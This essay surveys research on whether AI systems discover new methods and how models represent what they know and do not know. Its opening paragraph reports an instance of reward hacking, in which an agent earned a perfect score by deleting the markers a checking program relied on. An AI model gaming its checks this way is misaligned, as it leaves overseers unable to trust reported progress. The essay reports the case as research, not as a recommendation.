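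The scorer was a weak point. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have run tools they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program relied on. The search had no way to distinguish this from a real improvement, and people noticed it by reading the code.

A coding agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers does not necessarily do so. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the agent that does the task and the procedure that modifies it in one program, and lets the system rewrite both. The system developed aids such as a lasting memory and records of its own performance. Some of these carried over to new kinds of task, though the tasks and their scores still came from outside the system.

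DiscoRL searches for something more basic, the rule by which an agent learns. Researchers normally write such rules by hand, including the quantities that an agent should predict, such as future reward. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) replaces most of the rule with a neural network. Many agents play games at the same time. The network receives each agent's actions, predictions and subsequent rewards, and outputs targets that the agent's actions and predictions should move towards. Some of these predictions have no meaning set in advance, so the network can use them in whatever way helps.

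The system then calculates how a small change in the rule would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusts the network accordingly. It does this instead of proposing programs and selecting among them, and it uses no language model. The system keeps the trained network, which can train new agents in games the network wasn't trained on.

A rule discovered on 57 Atari games scored an average of 13.86 on those games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The rule did better than the leading rules designed by people, both on the Atari games and on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the discovery.

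People supplied the games, the rewards, the general form of the learning rule and a method for improving the rule that the system could not change. But they did not specify what an agent should predict beyond a few familiar quantities. Oh and colleagues found that some of the unspecified predictions anticipated large rewards and changes in the agent's behaviour.

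## Whether the methods machines find are new to them

Language models have learned from much of what people have written about solving problems. When training or search leads a model to a good method, the model may have worked it out, or it may have already learned it from text but seldom used it. Researchers have argued since 2025 about how to tell these cases apart, mostly in reinforcement learning.

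### Success in many attempts

Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Averaging the chance of at least one success in k attempts over a set of problems gives the share that the model can be expected to solve within k attempts.

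Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem. With more attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the larger of the original models solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

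A model's success rate on single attempts can rise even as it loses the ability to solve some problems. In this invented case with two problems, training makes the model much more reliable on the easier one but less reliable on the harder one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average, one attempt | 16% | 45% |
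| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at reaching solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. To check that the original models were not just guessing final answers, they examined 25 school mathematics problems that one original model rarely solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they tested this on only two problems. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, called distillation, did raise scores for every number of attempts tested. A model can therefore gain new methods, though in these experiments they came from the stronger model.

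A high pass@k does not by itself show that a model has a method. Someone who sets the four rings of the lettered lock at random has no method, but has a pass@1,000,000 of about 89%. Pass@k also counts a success even when the model cannot tell it from its failures. The checks on the reasoning are therefore essential, because they make it plausible that the original models had usable methods but rarely used them, at least for the problems that Yue and colleagues inspected.

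### Longer training

Nvidia researchers replied in 2025 with ProRL, which continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. They started from a small model that had already learned from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Long training tends to make a model's answers more and more alike, so ProRL penalises large departures from a reference copy of the model. It replaces that copy periodically so the model can keep changing. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL in *RL Grokking Recipe* as evidence that training can extend a model's abilities on tasks it does badly, particularly puzzles with letters arranged in a grid.

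Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested two versions of ProRL question by question, allowing 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each question. On about 3,400 questions, the newer version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On one set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL's first version got 96% right at the first attempt and the starting model only 12%, yet both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On leg-counting puzzles, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

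Luck explains some of these changes. If both models had a 1 in 4,096 chance of solving a question on each attempt, and each made 4,096 attempts, the question would count as gained 23% of the time and as lost 23% of the time. But luck produces gains and losses equally often, so it does not explain why losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

These results count against the claim that long training widens a model's range overall. They leave open whether some of the 48 gains involved new methods, because a model can learn one thing while it loses several others. More steps of the same kind may not settle this, since *BroRL* (2025) reports that the newer ProRL model had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Sampling more answers to each problem during training raised its mathematics score to 63.0, compared with 62.0 when training continued as before, so the way a model explores also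 affects what it learns.

### Learning to combine known skills

It is hard to say what is new to a model without knowing what it has already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, dealt with this by teaching a model 25 functions that change strings of letters, giving each a meaningless name. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". Another function reverses a string, so it turns "tiheas" into "saehit".

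The training had two stages:

1. Llama 3.1, in a version with 8 billion weights, solved problems with single functions while it could see their definitions. The researchers then removed the definitions and trained the model on its correct solutions, so it had to learn what each name meant.
2. The model saw only the names and practised on problems that nested two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)). It earned a reward for a correct final string and saw no worked examples.

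The test problems used functions that the second stage had left out. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to about 15% on four, although the model had never practised on more than two. Both the rewards and the two-function problems mattered. A model that practised with rewards on single functions stayed near zero on three nested functions, and one that learned by copying its own correct solutions to the two-function problems never passed 2.6%. On five nested functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found.

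The ability carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of the problems with three numbers. After training on nested string functions, it solved 35%. A model with the string training but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

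The string problems specify which functions to apply and in what order, so the model learned to carry out a combination without having to find one. Countdown is better evidence of finding combinations because the player has to choose one. Llama had also already been trained on many nested functions in ordinary code, so training on the string problems may have revived a general ability to work through them.

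*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 conference paper, removes this second doubt. The researchers trained a network from scratch on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the network solved problems that the earlier version rarely solved even when given many more attempts.

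Models seem to learn to combine skills only when they are rewarded for doing so. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised mathematical skills separately. They often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed problems that needed two together, and they stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to combine skills to the lack of any reward for it. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports this explanation with larger models and pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. People chose and joined the problems, so they had also decided that the models should learn to combine skills.

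### A strategy that did not appear

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a limit to what such training adds. They used arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 11, with arbitrary labels in place of the digits. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations, and ask for the result. Others give the operations and the result, and ask for the starting number.

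Suppose that adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number x gives 3. A solver working forwards writes x + 4 = 3 and finds that x is 10, because 10 + 4 = 14, which wraps round to 3. A solver working backwards subtracts 1 from 3 to get 2, then subtracts 3 to get −1, which wraps round to 10. Either strategy can solve either kind of problem, but each suits one kind better.

The researchers taught one model to work forwards, another to work backwards and a third to do both. All three got about 80% of the easy problems right. They then trained the models with rewards on longer problems. The model taught both strategies soon passed 95%, mainly because it learned which one to use for which problem. The others levelled off at about 60% and 50%, and neither invented the strategy it lacked.

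This doesn't contradict the experiment with string functions. In both, the models got better at using the parts they had and at longer chains of steps. The two groups disagree about what counts as a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues count the ability to nest known functions as a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat composing steps as an improvement of an old one. The negative result comes from a small model trained for at most 1,000 steps, so it shows that a missing strategy won't always appear, but it doesn't show that one never could.

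### From no successes to nearly all

Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward struggles with a problem that a model never solves, because every attempt earns the same score, even if some came closer than others. Sun and colleagues studied this with puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and invented a programming language for them, so the solutions could not have been in any model's training text.

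In one family of puzzles, a program has to accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion weights never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts at each puzzle, and training it with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, which helped at first, but progress soon stopped. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

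Partial credit helped the model in the same way that a binding ring helps the woman at the shed. Without it, she may have to try all 456,976 settings, because every wrong one fails in the same way. If she can tell when each ring is right, she needs at most 4 × 26 = 104 trials. Her clue comes from a flaw in the lock, while the model's came from test cases that people had written. People also decided when to switch rewards. The model still had to find the programs itself, since nobody showed it a correct one.

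This is the best evidence among these experiments that reinforcement learning can teach a model a method it could not use before. In separate tests with simulated bouncing balls, training carried over to harder cases and to some combinations of skills, but the model did poorly when the solution required a different kind of idea.

### Why the experiments disagree

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model could gain new abilities while its pass@k falls. Training often samples eight answers to each problem. If one is right, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts almost always include a success. Further training on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers more alike, and the model loses rare solutions to other problems.

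The researchers followed one model through 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number. When the researchers trained only on problems for which none of the eight answers was correct, the score with 256 attempts rose above the original model's on the harder tests.

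A refined version of their method raised pass@256 on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. On the other three tests, the method matched the original model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. Falling pass@k is thus weak evidence that a model has learned nothing new, but the demonstrated gains are small.

Whether reinforcement learning leads a model to new methods may depend on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that when a model had already studied worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made solutions it could already find more likely. When applied directly to a model trained only on text, it raised scores both with one attempt and with 32. The researchers suggest that this second model had to find its own solutions, but 32 attempts are too few to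 rule out that it could occasionally find them before reinforcement learning.

Two papers from November examine how training changes the inside of the network. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model is likely to produce but not how it represents errors in arithmetic. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also finds that a model's internal representations stay largely the same, which helps it most on problems that are already easy for it. Learning hard problems can still extend the range of problems it can solve, but it then forgets how to solve some easy ones. In unfamiliar subjects it has less to forget, so the gain is easier to see. This would explain why new puzzles have produced more encouraging results than standard mathematics tests.

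### Choosing an unusual tool

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argue that language models pass on knowledge without testing it. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), they studied novelty by asking children, adults and language models to choose an everyday object to replace a missing tool. The right choice depends on what the object can do rather than how often people mention it with the missing tool. For example, a person who has to draw a circle without a compass could trace the bottom of a teapot, although a ruler is more closely associated with compasses.

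*Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) reports that adults chose well 95.7% of the time, children 85.2%, GPT-4 75.9% and GPT-3.5 58.9%. On a companion task that tested imitation, GPT-4 scored 83.3% and people 84.9%. The psychologists took the models' lower scores on innovation as a sign that learning from text may not be enough.

*Reasoning about Affordances* counters that children trailed adults by more than GPT-4 trailed children, yet nobody concludes that children cannot innovate. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 also suggests that the gap between models and people was not fixed. These scores are for models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about those of 2026. A repeat of the experiment would need new objects, because the published ones may now be in the training text. Even a perfect score would show less than inventing a tool would, because the experimenter has already put the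 useful object among the choices.

### Skills that models write for themselves

*SkillsBench* (2026) tests whether written skills, which are folders of instructions that agents can read when needed, help with practical tasks. An agent attempts each task with no skill, with human-written skills, and with skills the model has written itself, and a program checks the results. In an early round of tests, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, human-written skills raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. Self-written skills lowered it by 1.3 points. In the latest version, which has 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, human-written skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 points.

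The benefit of good skills also shrinks when an agent has to find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when agents received good skills mixed with irrelevant ones or had to search a collection of about 34,000 skills.

The skills that the model wrote itself probably didn't help because writing down what it already knows gives it no new information. A skill written by a person, or one revised in response to results, can contain something the model lacks. *Skill∞* (2026) tested automatic methods that keep improving a skill, again on the SkillsBench tasks.

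| Skill available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model itself | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Improved by an earlier automatic method, SkillEvolver | 54.5% |
| Improved by Skill∞ | 60.7% |

Models can therefore produce skills at least as useful as human ones when they work within a procedure that people designed to improve those skills. The skills are specific to particular tasks, so the scores do not show whether an agent could use them on a different kind of problem.

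### Three grades of novelty

A method can be new in at least three senses, and more than one can apply to the same method. It is *new to the system* if the system could not use it before, even if people already knew it. It is a *new combination* if the system had the parts but had not put them together. It is *new to everyone* if nobody had found it before.

If Yue and colleagues' account is right, the improvements they measured have none of these kinds of novelty, because the models only became more reliable at what they could already do. The same is true of choosing between forward and backward arithmetic. The self-written skills in SkillsBench provide no evidence of a new method either. The skills that Skill∞ improved may be new to the system, if the system includes the stored skills as well as the network.

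The programs for the *Manufactoria* puzzles are the clearest case of methods new to the system. ProRL's 48 extra questions are weaker examples, because the starting model might have solved some of them with more attempts. The nested string functions, the rewriting rules and the three-step chains built from ordinary problems are new combinations. Using a teapot to draw a circle would also be a new combination if the model had not read about it, but choosing the teapot from a short list shows only that the model can recognise a new combination.

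AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications was new to everyone, as was the learning rule that DiscoRL found. Some of the mathematical results of 2026 may also have been new. But a system can find a new method without any change to its model, as AlphaEvolve did. Credit for its scheme belongs to the whole system, including the scorer that people wrote.

When comparing a machine's breadth with a person's, whether a method is new to the machine matters more than whether it is new to the world. The woman at the shed makes a tool when she works out how to open the lettered lock, even if every locksmith already knows the method. The *Manufactoria* result is closest to what she did, but people gave the model a well-chosen series of puzzles and a score for partial success.

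## How a machine can represent what it knows and does not know

A machine can look for a missing method only if it can detect that the method is missing. Logicians worked out how a machine could store explicit statements about its own knowledge decades before anyone could search a trained network for similar signals.

### A logic of knowledge

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka founded the modern logic of knowledge with his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). He added an operator K to ordinary logic, so that Kp means "the agent knows that p". On the usual reading, Kp is true if p holds in every situation compatible with the agent's information.

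Suppose the woman at the shed has learned only that the first letter of the lock's four-letter code is M. That leaves 26³ = 17,576 possible codes. The first letter is M in all of them, so she knows that it is M. The second letter is a vowel in only some of them, so she does not know whether it is a vowel.

K can also apply to statements that already contain K, so the logic can express knowledge about knowledge. Two principles matter here (¬ means "not" and → means "if … then"):

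- Positive introspection, Kp → KKp. If the agent knows something, she knows that she knows it.
- Negative introspection, ¬Kp → K¬Kp. If the agent does not know something, she knows that she does not know it.

Hintikka accepted positive introspection and rejected negative introspection. A database can satisfy both for the facts it lists, because a search either finds an entry or does not. But negative introspection is too strong for a reasoner that makes mistakes. Suppose the first letter is M and the woman is sure that it is N. She doesn't know that it is N, because nobody can know a falsehood. Negative introspection then implies that she knows she doesn't know it, although she is sure that she does. A reasoner that satisfied the principle could never be confidently wrong or overlook a question. Yet someone who has never heard of lettered locks is unaware of what she doesn't know about them.

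Computation also limits how well a machine can recognise what it does not know. Suppose a machine knows whatever follows from its stored statements. If those statements use "all" and "some" freely, a program that searches through proofs will eventually confirm anything that follows. When something does not follow, the search may run forever, and no program can recognise every such case, which is what negative introspection would require.

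In Hintikka's logic, an agent also knows every consequence of what she knows. Under it, anyone who knew the rules for placing dominoes would know at once that they cannot cover the cut chessboard. The operator therefore describes the information an agent has, which may be far more than she has worked out.

### Drawing conclusions from one's own ignorance

In *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985), the computer scientist Robert Moore explained that he knew he had no older brother because, if he had one, he would have known about him. Moore's autoepistemic logic, a logic for reasoning about one's own beliefs, captures this inference with an operator L, which means "I believe that".

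1. If I had an older brother, I would believe it: b → Lb.
2. Nothing I believe implies b, so I do not believe it: ¬Lb.
3. Therefore I have no older brother: ¬b.

If Moore then found a brother's birth certificate, step 2 would fail and he would withdraw the conclusion. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

Step 2 is circular, because what Moore's beliefs imply depends on which beliefs about his own beliefs they include. He dealt with this by defining when a whole set of beliefs T fits a set of premises A:

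T = everything that follows from A, together with Lp for each p in T and ¬Lp for each p not in T.

The premise about the brother allows exactly one such set, and it contains ¬b. But "If I believe p, then p is true" allows two sets, because belief in p can support itself. "If I do not believe p, then p is true" allows none, because p follows from the premise when the set leaves it out, but has no support once the set includes it.

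Hector Levesque expressed the idea more directly in *All I Know* (1990). Kp means that the agent knows at least p. Levesque added an operator O, where Op means that p is *all* the agent knows, so the situations compatible with her information are exactly those in which p is true. We can't infer that the woman doesn't know the second letter just because she knows the first, but we can if the first letter is all she knows about the code. A machine can make the same inference about itself. Levesque also proved that the sets of beliefs that fit his operator are the same as Moore's.

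These inferences are only as reliable as the premise that one would know the fact if it were true. If a complete railway timetable lists no train at noon, we can conclude that none leaves then, but a glance at the front of a padlock doesn't show that it has no keyhole, because the keyhole could be underneath. Someone has to tell the machine where its information is complete, or the machine has to find out.

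### Learners that predict correctly or admit ignorance

A learner can find out where its knowledge ends by keeping track of what its evidence leaves open. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this into a strict standard, KWIK. The learner starts with a set of possible rules, one of which is correct. It then receives a series of inputs, which an opponent may choose to be as awkward as possible. For each input it must either predict the output or answer "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it observes the output, possibly with noise. It has to meet two conditions:

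- The probability that it makes even one prediction that is off by more than ε is at most δ.
- It answers "I don't know" no more than a fixed number of times, which depends on ε, δ and the set of rules.

The second condition excludes a learner that never commits itself, like the person who says "I could be wrong" about every lock.

Li and colleagues illustrate the standard with a bar where one patron, the instigator, causes a fight whenever he or she is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner knows who is in the bar each evening and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. With four patrons, there are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to assign the two roles. The learner keeps a list of the assignments that fit what it has observed, and makes a prediction only when they all imply the same outcome.

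In this run, Ana is the instigator and Ben is the peacemaker.

| Patrons in the bar | Assignments that predict a fight | Learner's answer | What happens | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan | 0 of 12 | No fight | No fight | 12 |
| Ana, Cleo | 4 of 12 | I don't know | Fight | 4 |
| Ben, Dan | 0 of 4 | No fight | No fight | 4 |
| Ana, Ben | 1 of 4 | I don't know | No fight | 3 |
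| Ana | 1 of 3 | I don't know | Fight | 1 |
| Ana, Dan | 1 of 1 | Fight | Fight | 1 |

On the third evening, the learner can predict the outcome although it does not yet know who has which role. Whenever it answers "I don't know", the remaining assignments lead to different outcomes, so the actual outcome eliminates at least one of them. The correct assignment is never eliminated, so the learner can give that answer at most 11 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group might need to give it 16 times, once for every possible group.

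Knowing what the evidence leaves uncertain also helps a learner decide what to try next. In another example, an agent can take one of three routes and at first knows only some features of each road, not how much each feature adds to the cost. It tries the middle route, which costs 13. A standard statistical method then estimates 14 for each of the others, so an agent relying on it would always take the middle route. A KWIK learner can determine from its data that the bottom route costs more than 13, but part of the top route's cost remains unknown. It tries the top route and finds that it costs 12.

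The guarantee can require a learner to say "I don't know" many times. Suppose a rule has up to 40 yes-or-no conditions and gives "yes" only if all the relevant ones hold. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that is not allowed any mistakes can need on the order of 2²⁰, or about a million, admissions of ignorance. Noise also increases the number. To estimate how often a biased coin lands heads to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the learner may have to answer "I don't know" for 738 tosses. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* uses a compromise between KWIK and a standard that limits the number of mistakes.

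A more serious problem is that the correct rule has to be on the learner's list. If fights in the bar depended on football results, the learner could eliminate every assignment but one and then predict wrongly with complete confidence. It might never notice, because the standard guarantees that it sees the outcome only when it has said it doesn't know. The learner can represent which of the listed rules is true, but not that it lacks the concept it needs.

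Li and colleagues partly address this by combining learners that assume different kinds of rule. Suppose the inputs 2 and 8 gave the outputs 2 and 4. A learner that assumes the output is the distance from some fixed point calculates that the point is 4, and predicts 3 for the input 1. A learner that assumes a straight line predicts 5/3. Each gives a definite prediction, but the predictions differ, so the combined learner answers "I don't know". It then receives the correct output, 3, and drops the straight-line learner. This works only if at least one of the learners assumes the right kind of rule.

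### Estimates and disagreement in language models

A language model may contain information about what it knows, even though it has no list of rules to check off. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They sampled many answers to each question, recorded how often the model was right, and trained it to estimate its chance of answering correctly from the question alone. If 24 of 30 answers were correct, the estimate should be 80%. They called this estimate P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

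Adding a document with relevant information to the context raised the estimate, as it should, and so did giving hints for mathematical problems. On kinds of question left out of the training, the estimate still helped to separate questions the model could answer from those it could not, but the percentages were less accurate.

The experiment does not show that the model consults its own memory. Training could have taught it that questions about obscure dates are hard, which an outsider could also learn from the same results. The same doubt applies to *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), which uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's sense of what it can do. The model could get better at estimating its success by learning more about the questions rather than about itself.

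Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used disagreement between a model's own answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They ask a model the same question several times and sort the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

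Suppose someone asks a model ten times who invented a certain lock. If five answers name one person, three a second and two a third, the entropy of the answers, grouped by meaning, is about 1.5 bits. If all ten name the same person, it is 0, even if the model words each answer differently. If each wording counted as a separate answer, ten different wordings would give log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues found that grouping answers by meaning detects made-up answers better than treating each wording as separate.

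This method observes the model without intervening in it, and a separate procedure compares its answers. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, but the test does not require the model to represent its own uncertainty. Low entropy does not guarantee that an answer is true, because a model that has learned a common mistake about lettered locks may repeat it ten times out of ten.

### Signals that a name is familiar

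Researchers have to look inside the network to find a signal that the model itself uses. As a network processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, can rebuild each list from a few patterns in a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a place or a tone.

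Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active for one group but not the other.

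Some features did this for all four kinds of name. One responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine". Such a correlation could be a by-product that the model never uses, so the researchers changed the activations directly. If x is the list of activations and d is the pattern for a feature, they replaced x with

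x + αd,

where α sets the strength of the change. They tried this on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature made the smaller model, which has 2 billion weights, decline to answer almost every time. Preventing the network from using that pattern made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in the case of Wilson Brown it led the model to invent an answer.

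As a control, Ferrando and colleagues added ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. They also found that the "unknown" feature weakens the connections that normally carry facts about a name to where the model produces its answer, so the feature affects recall as well as refusal.

This is good evidence of a signal that varies with what the model can recall and guides what it does, which is what the woman at the shed needs. But the researchers warn that the signal may be specific to recalling facts and need not imply other kinds of self-knowledge. Their changes were about twice the size of the activations themselves, and the effects were weaker in two larger models. When asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name, the model tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features affected its answers only slightly.

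A model may also recognize a name without knowing the requested fact about it. In a separate test on questions that a model did answer, Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, linked to uncertainty. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, this feature could be used to tell which was wrong about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress that default. This suggests that confident errors could sometimes arise because a familiar name suppresses the refusal even though the model has no answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* supports the distinction between familiarity and truth. When Gemma predicted in Arabic where the Eiffel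 Tower is, it confidently chose Dubai, and changing the familiarity features still had its usual effect.

A model can also refuse to answer a question that it is able to answer. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a model that normally simplifies the square root of 27 correctly. When the instructions told it to play a preschool pupil, it said that the problem was for grown-ups. Its "I don't know" features also became more active, so they responded to the role it was playing. *Abstention geometry* likewise finds that an open model from Meta represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to abstain. A model may therefore have the right information without acting on it.

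### Reporting an injected concept

A person can often say what is on her mind. Language models produce similar statements, but they could have learned such statements from people's descriptions of themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

- It is accurate.
- It would change if the internal state changed.
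- The influence is internal, so the model is not merely reading its own earlier output.
- The model registers the state before putting it into words.

A model that correctly says it is a language model meets the first condition, but it may only be repeating what training taught it.

Lindsey tested the conditions by putting a known concept into the network. He recorded the activations when he asked a model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern specific to dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the word.

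Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength that Lindsey found. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. To test whether injections simply make the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns during unrelated questions that it normally answers with no, and it did not say yes more often. He had to make random patterns much stronger for them to have any effect, and the model then reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials.

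In a further experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put the irrelevant word "bread" into the model's own reply and then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model said it had intended the word. It therefore seems to check what it was representing before the word appeared, and not only whether the word fits.

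The injection experiment shows that an internal state can cause a correct report of that state, but the model usually failed to give one. In one trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm. Base models reported injections no more often than their false alarms would explain. Explaining the set-up to the model helped. When Lindsey instead asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the concept.

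He never demonstrated the fourth condition directly, and he notes that the mechanism could be shallow. The model's descriptions of how an injection feels may be invented. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test in which the model is told that half the trials contain no injection. A model that always answered yes would be right half the time, so the only informative result is the difference in how often it says yes between trials with and without an injection. Detecting an inserted concept is also a different task from noticing that one has no answer.

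### Concepts a model can put into words

Lindsey's test does not show which parts of its own activity a model can report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Anthropic, identifies a small part of this activity that seems to supply such reports. The team worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They measured how a small change in the activations at each layer affects what the model goes on to produce. If h is a list of activations at layer ℓ, and h_final is a list at the last layer for the same or a later token, they computed

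J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

over many positions in a thousand texts. The result is a table that says how strongly each number at layer ℓ tends to influence each number at the end. Applying it to the activations gives a score for every token, and the highest scores show which words the activations dispose the model to say, now or later. Averaging matters because it picks out concepts that the model could generally put into words, rather than those it happens to be about to say.

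For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" scored highly although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap also changed what the model reported thinking of. Asked to think of a sport and name it, the model named soccer, but after the researchers swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it named rugby.

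The researchers also repeated the injection test with these patterns. When they injected a concept while the model was reading the question, it reported that concept in most trials. Injecting "lightning" made it say the word only where the report called for it. A false report could also draw on a real state. When nothing had been injected and the researchers made the model begin by claiming to have detected a thought, its most likely choice was "elephant", which had already scored highly while it was reading the prompt.

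A control experiment tested whether any representation of a concept would work as well. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the full pattern for each concept and split it into a part built from these word-related patterns and a remainder. The word-related part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to try to change which item the model named. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the word-related part and in 5% with the remainder. When they held the word-related patterns fixed, the remainder had no effect.

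The model uses much more information than it can report in this way. In one experiment, researchers gave it a Spanish passage and swapped its pattern for "Spanish" with its pattern for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

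Information can also become reportable when a question requires it. A model continuing a text with lines of equal length broke them in about the right place, but no number appeared among the high-scoring words. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed the model's answer.

These results make it more plausible that a model can answer some questions about itself from its internal state. They also show why its reports about itself are not enough on their own, since the model processed the Spanish passage correctly but reported on it wrongly. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) compares the findings with a theory of conscious access in the human brain. That comparison concerns more than self-knowledge, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

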